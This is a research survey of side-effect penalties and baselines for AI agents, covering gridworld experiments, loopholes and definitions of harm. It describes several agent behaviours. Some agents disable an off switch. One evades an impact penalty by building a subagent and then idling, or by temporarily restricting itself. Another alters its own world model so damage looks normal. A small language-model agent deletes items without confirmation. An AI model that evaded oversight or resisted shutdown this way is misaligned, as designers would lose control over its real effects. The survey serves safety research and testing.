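$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; z_i) - R(s_t; z_i)\big).$$

Consider a room with three vases, ignoring discounting and the agent's position. Each vase is either intact or broken, so the room has eight possible states, and the agent can reach all of them while every vase is intact. Breaking one vase rules out the four states in which that vase is intact.

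| Vases broken | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

An agent penalized for unreachability has no reason to spare the other vases once it has broken one. Relative reachability gives it only a weak reason, because each further vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first would still add 0.5, about as much as breaking the other ninety-nine combined. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, which might correct this.

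Relative reachability also detects when an agent replaces one irreversible change with another. Suppose a room has two vases, and the agent breaks one when the other would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The agent can still reach two of the four possible states, the same number as in the baseline, but it can no longer reach one of the baseline's two. The penalty is therefore 0.25, for one lost state out of four. A penalty based only on the number of reachable states would be zero.

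Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies $m$ reward functions, and the attainable utility $V_j(s)$ is the most reward that the agent could collect from state $s$ onwards if function number $j$ were its goal. The deviation is the average difference from the baseline across all $m$ goals:

$$d_{AU} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \big|V_j(s_t) - V_j(s'_t)\big|.$$

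The goals can be random. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the one its designer cares about. In Turner and colleagues' small test worlds, five random goals were enough.

As usually defined, attainable utility penalises gains as well as losses, while relative reachability penalises only losses. Suppose an action reduces the attainable utility of one goal from 10 to 4 and raises that of another from 5 to 9. The average absolute change is 5, but the average loss, counting the gain as zero, is 3. Designers can penalise all changes or only losses with either measure.

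### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms made of squares. Besides Sushi and Vase, they used Box, from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, in which a box blocks the way to the goal. If the agent takes the shortest path, it pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out. A slightly longer path lets the agent push the box to the right, where it can still move it.

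The agent used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate of the value of each action in each state. It explored less and less over 9,000 episodes, then followed its learned policy for 1,000 more. The researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds. For each combination, they tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the highest performance score, which the agent never saw. A score of 1 means ideal behaviour, and 0 means the unsafe behaviour that the test is designed to detect.

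Turner and colleagues designed a fourth test, in which the agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reaches the goal. Krakovna and colleagues didn't run this test with the stepwise baseline, because the environment violated an assumption behind their rollouts.

| Baseline | Measure | Sushi | Vase | Box | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
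| Starting state | Relative reachability | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Starting state | Attainable utility | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Pass only if undiscounted | Fail | Pass |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | Pass | Pass only if undiscounted and counting losses only | Pass | Pass only if counting gains too |
| Inaction | Attainable utility | Pass | Mixed if counting losses only, otherwise fail | Pass | Pass only if counting gains too |
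| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Not run |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not run |
| Stepwise inaction | Attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not run |

The pass in Sushi happens for the wrong reason. The agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the unreachability of that baseline is always at its maximum of 1. Because the penalty is the same whether the agent takes the dish or leaves it, the agent has no incentive to interfere, but it would also have no incentive to avoid damage. The same weakness appears in Box. Moving the box in either direction puts the agent on the other side of it and makes the starting state unreachable, so the agent takes the shorter path and leaves the box in the corner.

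The exceptions in the Vase column depend on whether the measure penalises the rescue. Without discounting, taking the vase off the belt makes no state unreachable, because the agent could still put it back. A measure that counts only losses therefore gives no penalty, and the agent has nothing to offset. With discounting, the rescue counts as a small loss because a broken vase takes more steps to reach, and that loss is enough to make the agent put the vase back. Counting gains also leads to offsetting, because the rescue makes new states reachable.

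An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on Sushi and 0.98 on Vase, so those tests mainly show whether a penalty creates bad behaviour. Only Box, where the agent without a penalty scored 0, tests whether a penalty prevents ordinary damage. The tuning also makes the failures more informative than the passes. A failure means that none of the eight weights fixed the problem, but a pass used a weight chosen with the hidden score, which a designer wouldn't have in a real home or factory.

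### Leaving the off switch alone

The off-switch test is the main reason to penalise gains. If the agent does nothing, it shuts down and can achieve nothing more. Disabling the switch therefore increases what it can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage that. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains also discourages the agent from making useful improvements.

Turner and colleagues ran their own version of the test, which included the stepwise baseline, alongside four other gridworlds. Their full method, with stepwise inaction, rollouts and a penalty on both gains and losses, passed all five. The version that penalised only losses disabled the switch, and so did the version that compared only one step ahead, as their calculation had predicted. The version with the inaction baseline did not disable the switch but failed the offsetting test.

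The two teams got different results with the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the switch alone under every starting-state penalty, which the team thought was probably because disabling it is irreversible, while Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it. The penalty weight could explain the difference, since Krakovna and colleagues tuned it for each penalty and Turner and colleagues kept it at 0.67 in this comparison. Turner and colleagues report that their agent would have left the switch alone with a weight above 1. But at that weight it would also never have reached the goal in an ordinary task, because reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every attainable utility to zero.

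### Larger worlds

Relative reachability requires computing the reachability between every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds. Attainable utility needs one value estimate per goal. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applies the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. It uses a single goal, generated automatically from random exploration. The agent earns points for tasks such as creating grey cells, and disturbed patterns of green cells count as side effects.

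They compared this agent with one that had no penalty and one that was penalized for every cell that differed from the starting state. In the only task where new cells kept appearing at random, the attainable-utility agent earned 111% as much reward as the agent with no penalty and caused 39% as many side effects. The starting-state agent wandered and usually earned nothing. In two of the three static tasks, however, the starting-state agent caused fewer side effects than the attainable-utility agent, though it earned less reward. This pattern fits the Sushi result, since the starting state is a reasonable baseline only when the agent is the only source of change. The two penalties also measured deviation differently, so the baseline may not explain all of the difference.

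The size of the benefit is less certain. In the easiest static task, the attainable-utility agent caused 27.8% of the side effects of the agent with no penalty, but in a separate set of runs on that task with the same default settings, it caused just over half. The researchers also tested the agents in the worlds where they had trained.

The side-effect score also needed a baseline, so it compared the green cells at the end of each episode with those that would have been there if the world had evolved without the agent. An agent trained with a stepwise baseline was therefore scored against a baseline of inaction from the start of the episode.

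SafeLife is still a simple grid world, and *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures remain limited to such worlds, mainly because they require the designer to observe the state of the environment.

### When the agent should undo its effects

Stepwise inaction removes the incentive to offset, but some offsetting is desirable. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout assumes that it will do nothing afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the baseline already includes the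 broken vase and the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

A baseline of inaction since the start handles this correctly, because the vase would be intact if the agent had never opened the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended returning to that baseline. They also formally defined an incentive to interfere. An agent has this incentive if, when the task reward is set to zero and only the side-effect term remains, some policy does better than the baseline policy of doing nothing.

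Their new method rewards the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. On its own, this made the agent take the sushi in every episode, because a future task might need it. They then used doing nothing as the baseline, ignoring tasks that would have become impossible anyway if the agent had not acted, and the interference stopped. They proved that this version never creates an interference incentive in a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result. In such worlds, it creates the same incentives as relative reachability. When a small neural network approximated the method, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. In Box, the agent caused 0.22 side effects per episode with or without the baseline.

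If the baseline is again what would have happened had the agent done nothing since the start, the agent again has a reason to put the rescued vase back in danger. One answer is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is safe, so that putting it back loses more reward than it saves in penalties. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. The rewards may be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage, many tasks have no clear moment of completion, and an agent that keeps receiving rewards after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off.

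They suggest separating the two kinds of offsetting by cause. An intact vase is the purpose of the rescue, so the agent should leave it alone. An open door is only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent should be free to close it. This requires a causal model of the task and a definite goal. Lindner and colleagues considered offsetting unsolved in 2021.

### Which changes are bad, and how much they should cost

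Even a good baseline doesn't show whether a change is harmful. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste beyond what an idle plant would produce. It might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. No penalty weight fixes this, because any weight low enough to keep the plant running also permits the toxic reaction.

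*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also uses a world without the agent as a reference point, but it compares outcomes by the designer's preferences. An agent's performance is detrimental if its expected value falls below the value of not deploying it. A robot that knocks over a vase and does nothing useful falls just below that value. To define how far below is catastrophic, the paper adds a second reference value, that of a world unrelated to human preferences, in which the benefits of past human work are gone. Comparing outcomes by preferences distinguishes toxic waste from oxygen, but it requires the designer's full preferences, which the side-effect penalty was meant to do without. The definition is therefore more useful for analysing risk than for training an agent.

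Chance events cause a different problem. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that swings a very close election by serving a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits. The world then differs greatly from the baseline, though any trivial event could have swung the election too. They propose comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the AI, so that effects nobody could have predicted mostly cancel out. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no side-effect penalty that implemented this proposal.

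The designer also has to choose the weight without seeing the hidden performance score. In 2019, Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of useful weights can be very narrow, so a single reduction may take the agent from doing nothing to causing damage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts the weight while the system runs, which gives a formal guarantee on how often violations occur.

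## Checking a side-effect baseline for loopholes

Stepwise inaction, combined with either relative reachability or attainable utility, passed every gridworld test that Krakovna and colleagues ran on it. But those tests cover only a few kinds of failure. Researchers have described other situations in which a sensible-looking baseline fails to penalize damage, and a designer can test a new proposal against each of them.

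### A dangerous default

Suppose an agent is driving along a winding road with a cup of coffee in the car. If it does nothing at any point, the car will crash and spill the coffee. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent with a stepwise inaction baseline can therefore spill the coffee without penalty.

The same default distorts the penalty for steering. Relative reachability counts only losses, and a car on the road has lost nothing compared with a wreck, so steering carries no penalty. Attainable utility usually counts gains as well. An agent can achieve far more with a working car than with a wreck, so every turn of the wheel that prevents a crash counts as a large effect. Spilling the coffee would even reduce the penalty slightly, because it makes the car a little more like the wreck.

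Starting the baseline earlier helps only if the car was parked at the time. Lindner and colleagues note that when an agent takes over a moving car from a human driver, doing nothing from the start also leads to a crash. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this research, extends the problem to any task that is harmful to interrupt.

In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna, posting online as Vika (2020), answered a reader who objected that the baseline should never contain a disaster. Krakovna replied that the baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen, and that its purpose is to avoid blaming the agent for events it didn't cause. If someone dies while the agent is switched off, that death is not part of the agent's impact. This is a good answer for an agent that hasn't been deployed yet,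 but a weaker one for an agent that is already in control.

The obvious fix is to choose a better default, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues suggest this but admit that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Experts could write a safe policy for each task, though Lindner and colleagues warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. In the discussion of Krakovna's post, Alexander Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens. Marklund and colleagues describe a related proposal by Kosoy, which compares an agent's performance with that of one that always delegates to a human. In the driving example, delegating would be much safer than letting go of the wheel, as long as someone is ready to take over.

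Krakovna told the podcast AXRP (2021) that toy environments usually have a noop, an action that does nothing, but that inaction is not so well defined in the real world, which is one obstacle to using side-effect penalties there.

### Delayed effects

As the open front door example showed, inaction rollouts can penalise delayed damage too early to give the agent a reason to prevent it. Krakovna's post gives a more serious example, in which an agent drives along a straight road from A to B and is rewarded on arrival. Once the agent accelerates, the car keeps moving at a constant speed if the agent does nothing. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light.

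The agent incurs the penalty for hitting the pedestrian when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. By the time it reaches the light, the collision has become the default outcome, so hitting the pedestrian adds no further penalty.

The table shows the total penalty for each choice, assuming the collision counts as a deviation of 10 and ignoring smaller effects such as the car's position.

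| Baseline and measure | Run the light | Stop at the light |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts, losses only | 10 | 10 |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts, gains and losses | 10 | 20 |
| Inaction since the start | 10 at every step after the collision | 0 |

If the penalty counts only losses, stopping and running the light receive the same penalty, and running the light gets the agent to B sooner. Counting gains as well makes things worse, because the agent is then penalized for saving the pedestrian, which departs from the default. If the baseline is inaction since the start, the car is still parked at A and the pedestrian is unharmed, so the agent has a reason to stop.

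Braking undoes the effect of accelerating, so it is a form of offsetting. This creates the conflict Krakovna describes, in which a stepwise baseline removes the incentive to put a rescued vase back in danger but also removes the incentive to brake. The starting-state baseline avoids this conflict but brings back the incentive to interfere with other people.

Krakovna prefers the continuing task reward that Lindner and colleagues object to, but the post also describes a hybrid for tasks with occasional rewards. Each time the agent earns a task reward, the designer restarts the inaction baseline from the current state. After the agent rescues the vase, the new baseline contains a rescued vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. On the road, the agent earns no reward before B, so the baseline car stays parked at A and the agent still has a reason to brake. The designer also needs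 rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode to catch damage the agent has set in motion that hasn't happened yet.

The hybrid doesn't require a continuing reward, but it doesn't work for a task that gives a small reward at every step. The baseline would restart each time, which would make the hybrid the same as stepwise inaction.

Naiff and Goel consider another compromise, in which the agent plans several steps at once and compares the plan with doing nothing for the same period. The agent then has a reason to close a door it opened a minute ago, but no reason to reverse a change from last year that people have come to rely on. The penalty still doesn't cover damage that appears after the period ends.

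The baseline of inaction since the start is also awkward for training, because it depends on how much time has passed, and standard reinforcement learning methods work best when the reward depends only on the current situation. Krakovna suggests sampling a single baseline state from the inaction rollout, or calculating one penalty at the start by comparing the agent's planned behaviour with inaction.

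In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong argued that the red-light example shows why a penalty needs information about meaning, since a dead pedestrian is bad but a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the baseline should encourage the agent to undo any delayed effect, and that the deviation measure should give the pedestrian more weight because hitting a person removes more options than startling a pigeon. Whether hitting a person removes more options depends on whose options the measure counts. Turner acknowledged in the same discussion that some effects, such as a vase breaking on the other side of the planet, are too distant to change the agent's own options.

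### Delegation

An agent can also avoid a penalty by getting something else to do the work. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, describes a grid where an agent earns a reward the first time any robot steps on a blue button. The penalty is based on attainable utility for a single goal, reaching a red button. The agent has the parts to build another robot, called a subagent, and proceeds as follows.

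1. It assembles the subagent without legs. This doesn't change how quickly the agent itself could reach the red button, so there is no penalty.
2. It programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then act freely in pursuit of the reward. Because of the delay, the subagent can't get in the agent's way if the agent heads for the red button, so the penalty is still zero.
3. It attaches the legs and switches the subagent on.
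4. From then on, the agent takes a noop at every step.

Since the agent's last action was a noop, the actual state and the stepwise baseline are identical:

$$s_t = s'_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d(s_t; s'_t) = 0.$$

The penalty is now zero whatever the subagent does. This last step works for any deviation measure, because the distance between a state and itself is always zero.

Krakovna replied that the designer can still penalise the act of building the subagent, for example by adding an auxiliary reward for reaching any state other than the one just before the subagent existed. If nothing else changes, a rollout without the subagent stays in that state while a rollout with it leaves, so the agent incurs a penalty when it builds the subagent. In a world that changes by itself, both rollouts would leave that state, and this reward would no longer distinguish them.

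Armstrong, in *Stuart_Armstrong comments on Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, first answered that this requires a general way of identifying subagents, which is probably impossible. Krakovna disagreed, because the designer only has to recognise the earlier state. Armstrong's second answer is harder to dismiss. The penalty has to make building a subagent worse for the agent than doing the task directly, but the agent incurs it only once. The subagent can also control the auxiliary rewards very precisely, which may keep that single penalty small. Any penalty weight low enough to permit useful work might therefore also permit building the subagent.

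The agent can evade the penalty if the rollouts assume that it will follow some policy other than noops. It can program the subagent to preserve the agent's abilities if the agent follows that policy, and otherwise to act without restriction. The rollouts then show no change, but in reality the agent performs noops, which leave the subagent free to act. If the rollouts consist of noops, the subagent can't distinguish them from reality, so its real behaviour appears in them. The same is true if the rollouts use the agent's actual policy, as Lindner and colleagues suggest. The penalty then works roughly like an inaction baseline that begins when the agent builds the subagent.

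Using inaction since the start as the baseline closes part of the loophole, but not for every measure. In one of Armstrong's grids, the agent gets a penalty if it comes within eight squares of the red button, so it must take a long detour to reach the blue one. But a subagent can walk straight past the red button while the agent stays at its base. Attainable utility measures how easily the agent could get the red button pressed, and the agent is no closer to it, so it avoids the penalty.

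This works only if the agent gives up control of the subagent. If the agent could order the subagent onto the red button, its own attainable utility would rise and the penalty would return. The subagent is still restricted, but less than the agent was, because the penalty applies only if the subagent is actually going to press the red button, not merely if it could.

A penalty for losing abilities is harder to evade. If the agent gives its own legs to an independent subagent, it can no longer reach the red button and incurs a penalty. It can avoid this penalty only by keeping the subagent under its orders. Armstrong therefore concludes that subagents undermine the purpose of attainable utility (limiting power) much more than the purpose of relative reachability (preserving options).

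Another measure, Armstrong and Levinstein's "twenty billion questions", compares the real world with the baseline on a huge number of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. These facts don't refer to the agent's abilities, so a change counts the same whether the agent or a subagent makes it. The table summarises which penalties survive.

| Baseline | Twenty billion questions | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
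|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction without rollouts | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Inaction since the start | Survives | Survives | Limit on losses survives, limit on gains fails |

Survival here means only that a subagent doesn't cancel the penalty. Naiff and Goel point out that relative reachability would still fail if an agent had enough power to cause great damage while keeping all its options open. They also note that the agent could persuade a human to act for it instead of building a robot.

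Armstrong worked these cases out with diagrams and mathematics, not by training agents, and corrected the section on rollouts after a reader found a flaw in it. Such mistakes are easy to make. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna on AXRP, described finding an error in an old analysis of what relative reachability would do in one example. The central argument about noops is simple enough to trust without an experiment, but it is much less certain whether a trained agent would find the more elaborate schemes.

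### Consistency over time

An agent is time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own later choices. Someone could exploit this with a money pump, charging the agent for restrictions that do it no good. *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (Armstrong, 2020) shows how a side-effect penalty can make an agent behave this way.

The example again has a blue button that earns a reward and a red button that defines attainable utility. The short route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within three squares of the red one. The long route takes 46 steps and never comes closer than seven squares. With a stepwise baseline, moving from $n$ squares away to $n-1$ costs

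$$\gamma^{n-1} - \gamma^{n}.$$

When the robot walks steadily towards the red button, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total penalty for going from seven squares away to three is $\gamma^3 - \gamma^7$, or about 0.038 if $\gamma = 0.99$. Walking back adds the same penalty again, because the measure includes losses too.

Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south, towards the red button, for a certain number of turns. It incurs one penalty for the block, because the block makes the red button harder to reach. It can then take the short route without further penalties, because however close it gets to the red button, it must still wait for the block to end before pressing it. Armstrong calculates that this plan beats both of the original routes.

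The robot was never going to press the red button, so the block's only effect is to make the penalty smaller.

The post's argument covers the initial-state, inaction and stepwise inaction baselines, though its opening names only the last. If the baseline is the starting state or inaction since the start, the comparison robot stays seven squares from the red button, so the real robot benefits from making sure that it can't reach the button in fewer than seven turns.

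Changing the baseline therefore doesn't solve this problem, which comes from measuring what the agent could do. Armstrong argues in his work on subagents that an agent can evade any such penalty by restricting its own future actions, and that delegation is just one way to do that. The "twenty billion questions" approach avoids the problem because it measures what happens to the world.

One reply to Armstrong's post argued that self-restriction can be good, because an agent might gain only the narrow power it needs instead of power in general. That makes sense for a lasting restriction, but a block that ends a few turns later doesn't protect anyone. A designer can test whether the penalty encourages such temporary blocks by offering the agent one, with no loss of reward, on an action it has no use for. If the agent accepts only when the penalty is on, the penalty is creating the wrong incentive.

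### The future-tasks method

Krakovna and colleagues prove that their future-tasks method creates no incentive to interfere in deterministic worlds. The proof depends on how the method calculates its reward. At step $T$, the agent is in state $s_T$. The algorithm also runs a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the start for the same number of steps and reaches $s'_T$. It then picks a goal state at random as a possible future task, and two hypothetical agents try to reach it, one starting from $s_T$ and the other from $s'_T$.

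The agent earns the future-task reward only when both imaginary agents have reached the goal. If the first needs $n$ steps and the second needs $n'$, the reward is

$$\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}.$$

Suppose the real agent needs 5 steps to reach the goal and the baseline agent needs 20. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward is 0.82, the same as if both needed 20, so the real agent gains nothing from being faster than the baseline. If the baseline agent can never reach the goal, the reward is zero whatever the real agent does. This is why the real agent leaves the sushi alone.

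Under this formula, an agent that does nothing earns $\gamma^{n'}$ for each task, because it is always in the same state as the baseline. Any other policy earns $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$, which can't be larger. This is true for every task at every step, so it is also true for the total. Therefore, no policy does better than doing nothing when there is no task reward.

The method also reduced ordinary side effects. In the game Soko-coin, the agent has to collect coins without pushing boxes into places where it can't get them out. With two boxes, an agent without the extra reward caused 2 side effects per episode, and so did one rewarded only for being able to return to the starting state. The exact future-tasks method caused none, and a neural-network approximation caused 0.53. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. The approximation caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared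 with 3 without the extra reward.

Chance makes the baseline harder to define. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't interfere on those occasions, but it shouldn't break the vase on the others. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the same chance events need to occur in the real world and the baseline. A simulator can do this by fixing its random numbers, but nobody can do it in a real room. Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing probabilities. This averages over chance, so the agent isn't blamed for unpredictable weather, but a 10% chance that the vase breaks doesn't show whether it would have broken on a particular day.

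Someone also has to supply the method's baseline policy. Krakovna and colleagues leave that choice outside the scope of their work and acknowledge that it may not be obvious in many settings. The proof therefore shows that the method respects the baseline it is given, but doesn't show that the baseline is safe. If the car starts out moving and the designer chooses noops as the baseline policy, the baseline still includes a crash. The method also creates the same incentives as relative reachability in deterministic worlds, so it doesn't discourage an agent from gaining power through a subagent.

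### Choices that remain open

In 2021, Lindner and colleagues still lacked a safe default for tasks that need continuous control, a baseline that allows only useful offsetting, and a good policy for rollouts. Designers also had no reliable way to assign values to different side effects or choose the penalty's weight.

Chaotic environments make these choices harder. An agent's ordinary movements could eventually change the weather, so every action may lead to a world very different from the baseline. A high penalty weight would then stop the agent from acting at all, while a low one could allow serious damage. The problem is less serious when only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have such large effects, because the agent can avoid them and still do its job.

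A more capable agent can make the problem worse because it can predict more of these consequences. Describing the world in less detail may help. For example, an agent forecasting sales doesn't need to model each customer. But a storm would still show up in a coarse description, and an advanced agent may need to change its description of the world to improve its predictions.

Naiff and Goel add that the agent uses its own model of the world to predict both the baseline and the effects of its actions. It could therefore reduce the penalty by altering that model until the damage looks normal. A proof about the baseline doesn't help if the agent can change the prediction the baseline depends on. Naiff and Goel found little research on this problem in 2023.

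Choosing a baseline also doesn't remove the need to learn what people care about. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna agreed that a useful penalty probably can't be independent of human values, but still saw a possible advantage in keeping the penalty separate from the task reward, because people could inspect the penalty more easily.

### Tests with language-model agents

By late 2026, researchers were testing language-model agents for side effects, but they rarely tested the choice of baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adapts attainable utility to such agents but assumes the designer has already chosen a baseline action, such as deferring or doing nothing.

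Other tests use fixed rules. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built EffectWorld, a simulated office where an agent uses tools to manage email, calendars and tasks. Each tool is labeled as only reading information, making a change that the agent can correct later, or doing something irreversible. A program checks that the agent gets confirmation before irreversible actions, reads information before changing it, and doesn't repeat actions such as creating an event.

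Before training, the small model Qwen3-4B deleted items or sent messages without confirmation 94 times in one set of tests. Training raised its success rate from 53% to 99% on office tasks and from 74% to 83% on online shopping tasks, which were not part of its training. But its habit of asking for confirmation only partly carried over to new tools. These rules don't require choosing a default, because deleting a file without permission is wrong whatever would have happened otherwise, but they do depend on the labels being right.

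EffectWorld does contain one comparison with a world in which the agent did less. To find unnecessary actions, Kovalenko and Redchych use a program that removes a tool call, replays the remaining calls and checks whether the final state is the same. This is close to a stepwise baseline whose rollout follows the agent's actual policy. The same replay could also measure the side effects of a single action.

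*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) also runs a comparison in an identical world. It had 16 models manage simulated businesses for a quarter at a time and compared their profits, over 859 valid runs, with those of a fixed buying rule. A fixed buying rule is a more sensible default for a shop than doing nothing, much as following the road is for a car. But the comparison measures how well the agent runs the business, not its side effects.

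Delegation is a good loophole to test first, because an agent with computer access may be able to start a script or another agent with a single command. With a stepwise baseline and no rollouts, the agent could then do nothing while the script deleted files, and the penalty would stay at zero. A developer could test this by letting an agent either delete the files directly or start a script that deletes them an hour later. The penalty for starting the script should be at least as high as the penalty for deleting the files directly.

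## Choosing the default when judging harm

A side-effect baseline describes the state of the world, but whether an act harms someone depends on how well off that person is. The most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account. In its standard wording, an act harms a person overall if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it (Carlson 2018).

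The words "without it" leave open what would have happened instead. Suppose guidelines tell a doctor to give a patient a treatment that would have worked, but the doctor gives nothing and the patient dies. If the default is giving the treatment, the doctor harmed the patient. If the default is no treatment, the doctor did no harm, because he did what the default prescribes. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) applies this second default to a bystander who has no duty to treat anyone. The bystander did no harm, though failing to help may still be wrong. The doctor and the bystander acted the same way with the same result, so whether we judge them differently on harm depends only on the default we choose for each.

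### A default action

Richens and colleagues therefore make the default action an explicit input. For a patient who received action $a$ and had outcome $y$, they define the harm compared with the default action $\bar{a}$ as

$$h(a, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar{a}} = y^* \mid a, y)\, \max\big(0,\; U(\bar{a}, y^*) - U(a, y)\big).$$

Here $U$ is the patient's utility, a number for how good a result is for that person, and $y^*$ is an outcome the default might have produced. The formula averages how much better off the patient would have been under the default, counting zero wherever the default would have been no better. A matching formula measures benefit, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the action's expected utility minus the default's.

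The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. The table shows what happens to 100 patients, assuming the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have survived without treatment.

| Without treatment | With treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
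|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 50 | 40 |
| Lives | Dies | 0 | 10 |
| Dies | Lives | 30 | 40 |
| Dies | Dies | 20 | 10 |

Both treatments leave 80 patients alive, so an agent that maximises survival has no reason to prefer either. But treatment 2 kills 10 patients who would have lived, so its expected harm is 0.1, while treatment 1's is 0. Richens and colleagues subtract $\lambda$ times the harm from the utility, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. With $\lambda = 1$, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

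That result depends on the default being no treatment. If we measure each treatment against the other, each has an expected harm of 0.16, because 16 of the 20 patients who die under one would have survived under the other. A doctor who gives no treatment causes an expected harm of 0 if the default is no treatment and 0.3 if it is treatment 1.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also defines harm relative to another action. Its harm rate is the share of people who would have done better under an action that is worse on average. Treatment 2 saves 30 more patients per 100 than no treatment, and its harm rate is 10%.

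### Smaller doses and safer investments

To see how much benefit is lost in practice by avoiding harm, Richens and colleagues used a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to the results of randomised trials. The model predicts how much a daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms. They used a dose of zero as the default. The dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 mg. With $\lambda = 100$, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, a lower dose could cut the expected harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by only 2%.

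This was a calculation, and no patient received a dose because of it. Utility measured only symptom reduction, so "harm" meant that a patient's symptoms would have improved more without the drug, and other side effects didn't count. Still, the trade-off suggests that a designer who only maximises the average effect may accept a lot of avoidable harm.

Penalising harm also differs from penalising risk. In another example, Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never picks the guaranteed $10, however the designer sets the penalty, because it also counts the market swings that Alice had already accepted. If the assistant instead penalises harm, with leaving the investment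 alone as the default, it picks the guaranteed $10 once $\lambda$ is above about 12.

Richens and colleagues prove that a designer can't, in general, get the same effect by giving a lower reward for deaths after treatment 2. For any reward based only on actions and their outcomes, some change in how patients respond will make the reward favour a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent trains again after the change. The theorem doesn't show that such a change is likely.

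### A default level of welfare

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility $d$. By their definition, an act harms a person if it meets two conditions:

1. The person's outcome has a utility below $d$.
2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

The level $d$ is an absolute reference point, because whether an outcome falls below it doesn't depend on which other acts were available. The definition still needs the second condition, which is a comparison. Suppose the default is being alive and healthy, and the best possible surgery for a disease gives only temporary relief. A patient who has the surgery ends up below the default, but no available act would have been better, so the surgeon did no harm.

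Beckers and colleagues argue that a default utility handles accidents better than a default action. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor has caused zero harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that this zero means only that the treatment is no worse than itself, and that to find out whether the drug hurt the patient, the default should be no treatment. This answers the objection, but a hospital that records harm against a single default will then miss some harms.

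If the default utility $d$ is set at an ordinary standard of living, a lottery winner who loses half the jackpot to a thief would not count as harmed, because the winner is still rich. Beckers and colleagues let $d$ vary with the context, so a designer could set it at the full jackpot, but $d$ would then no longer be a general minimum.

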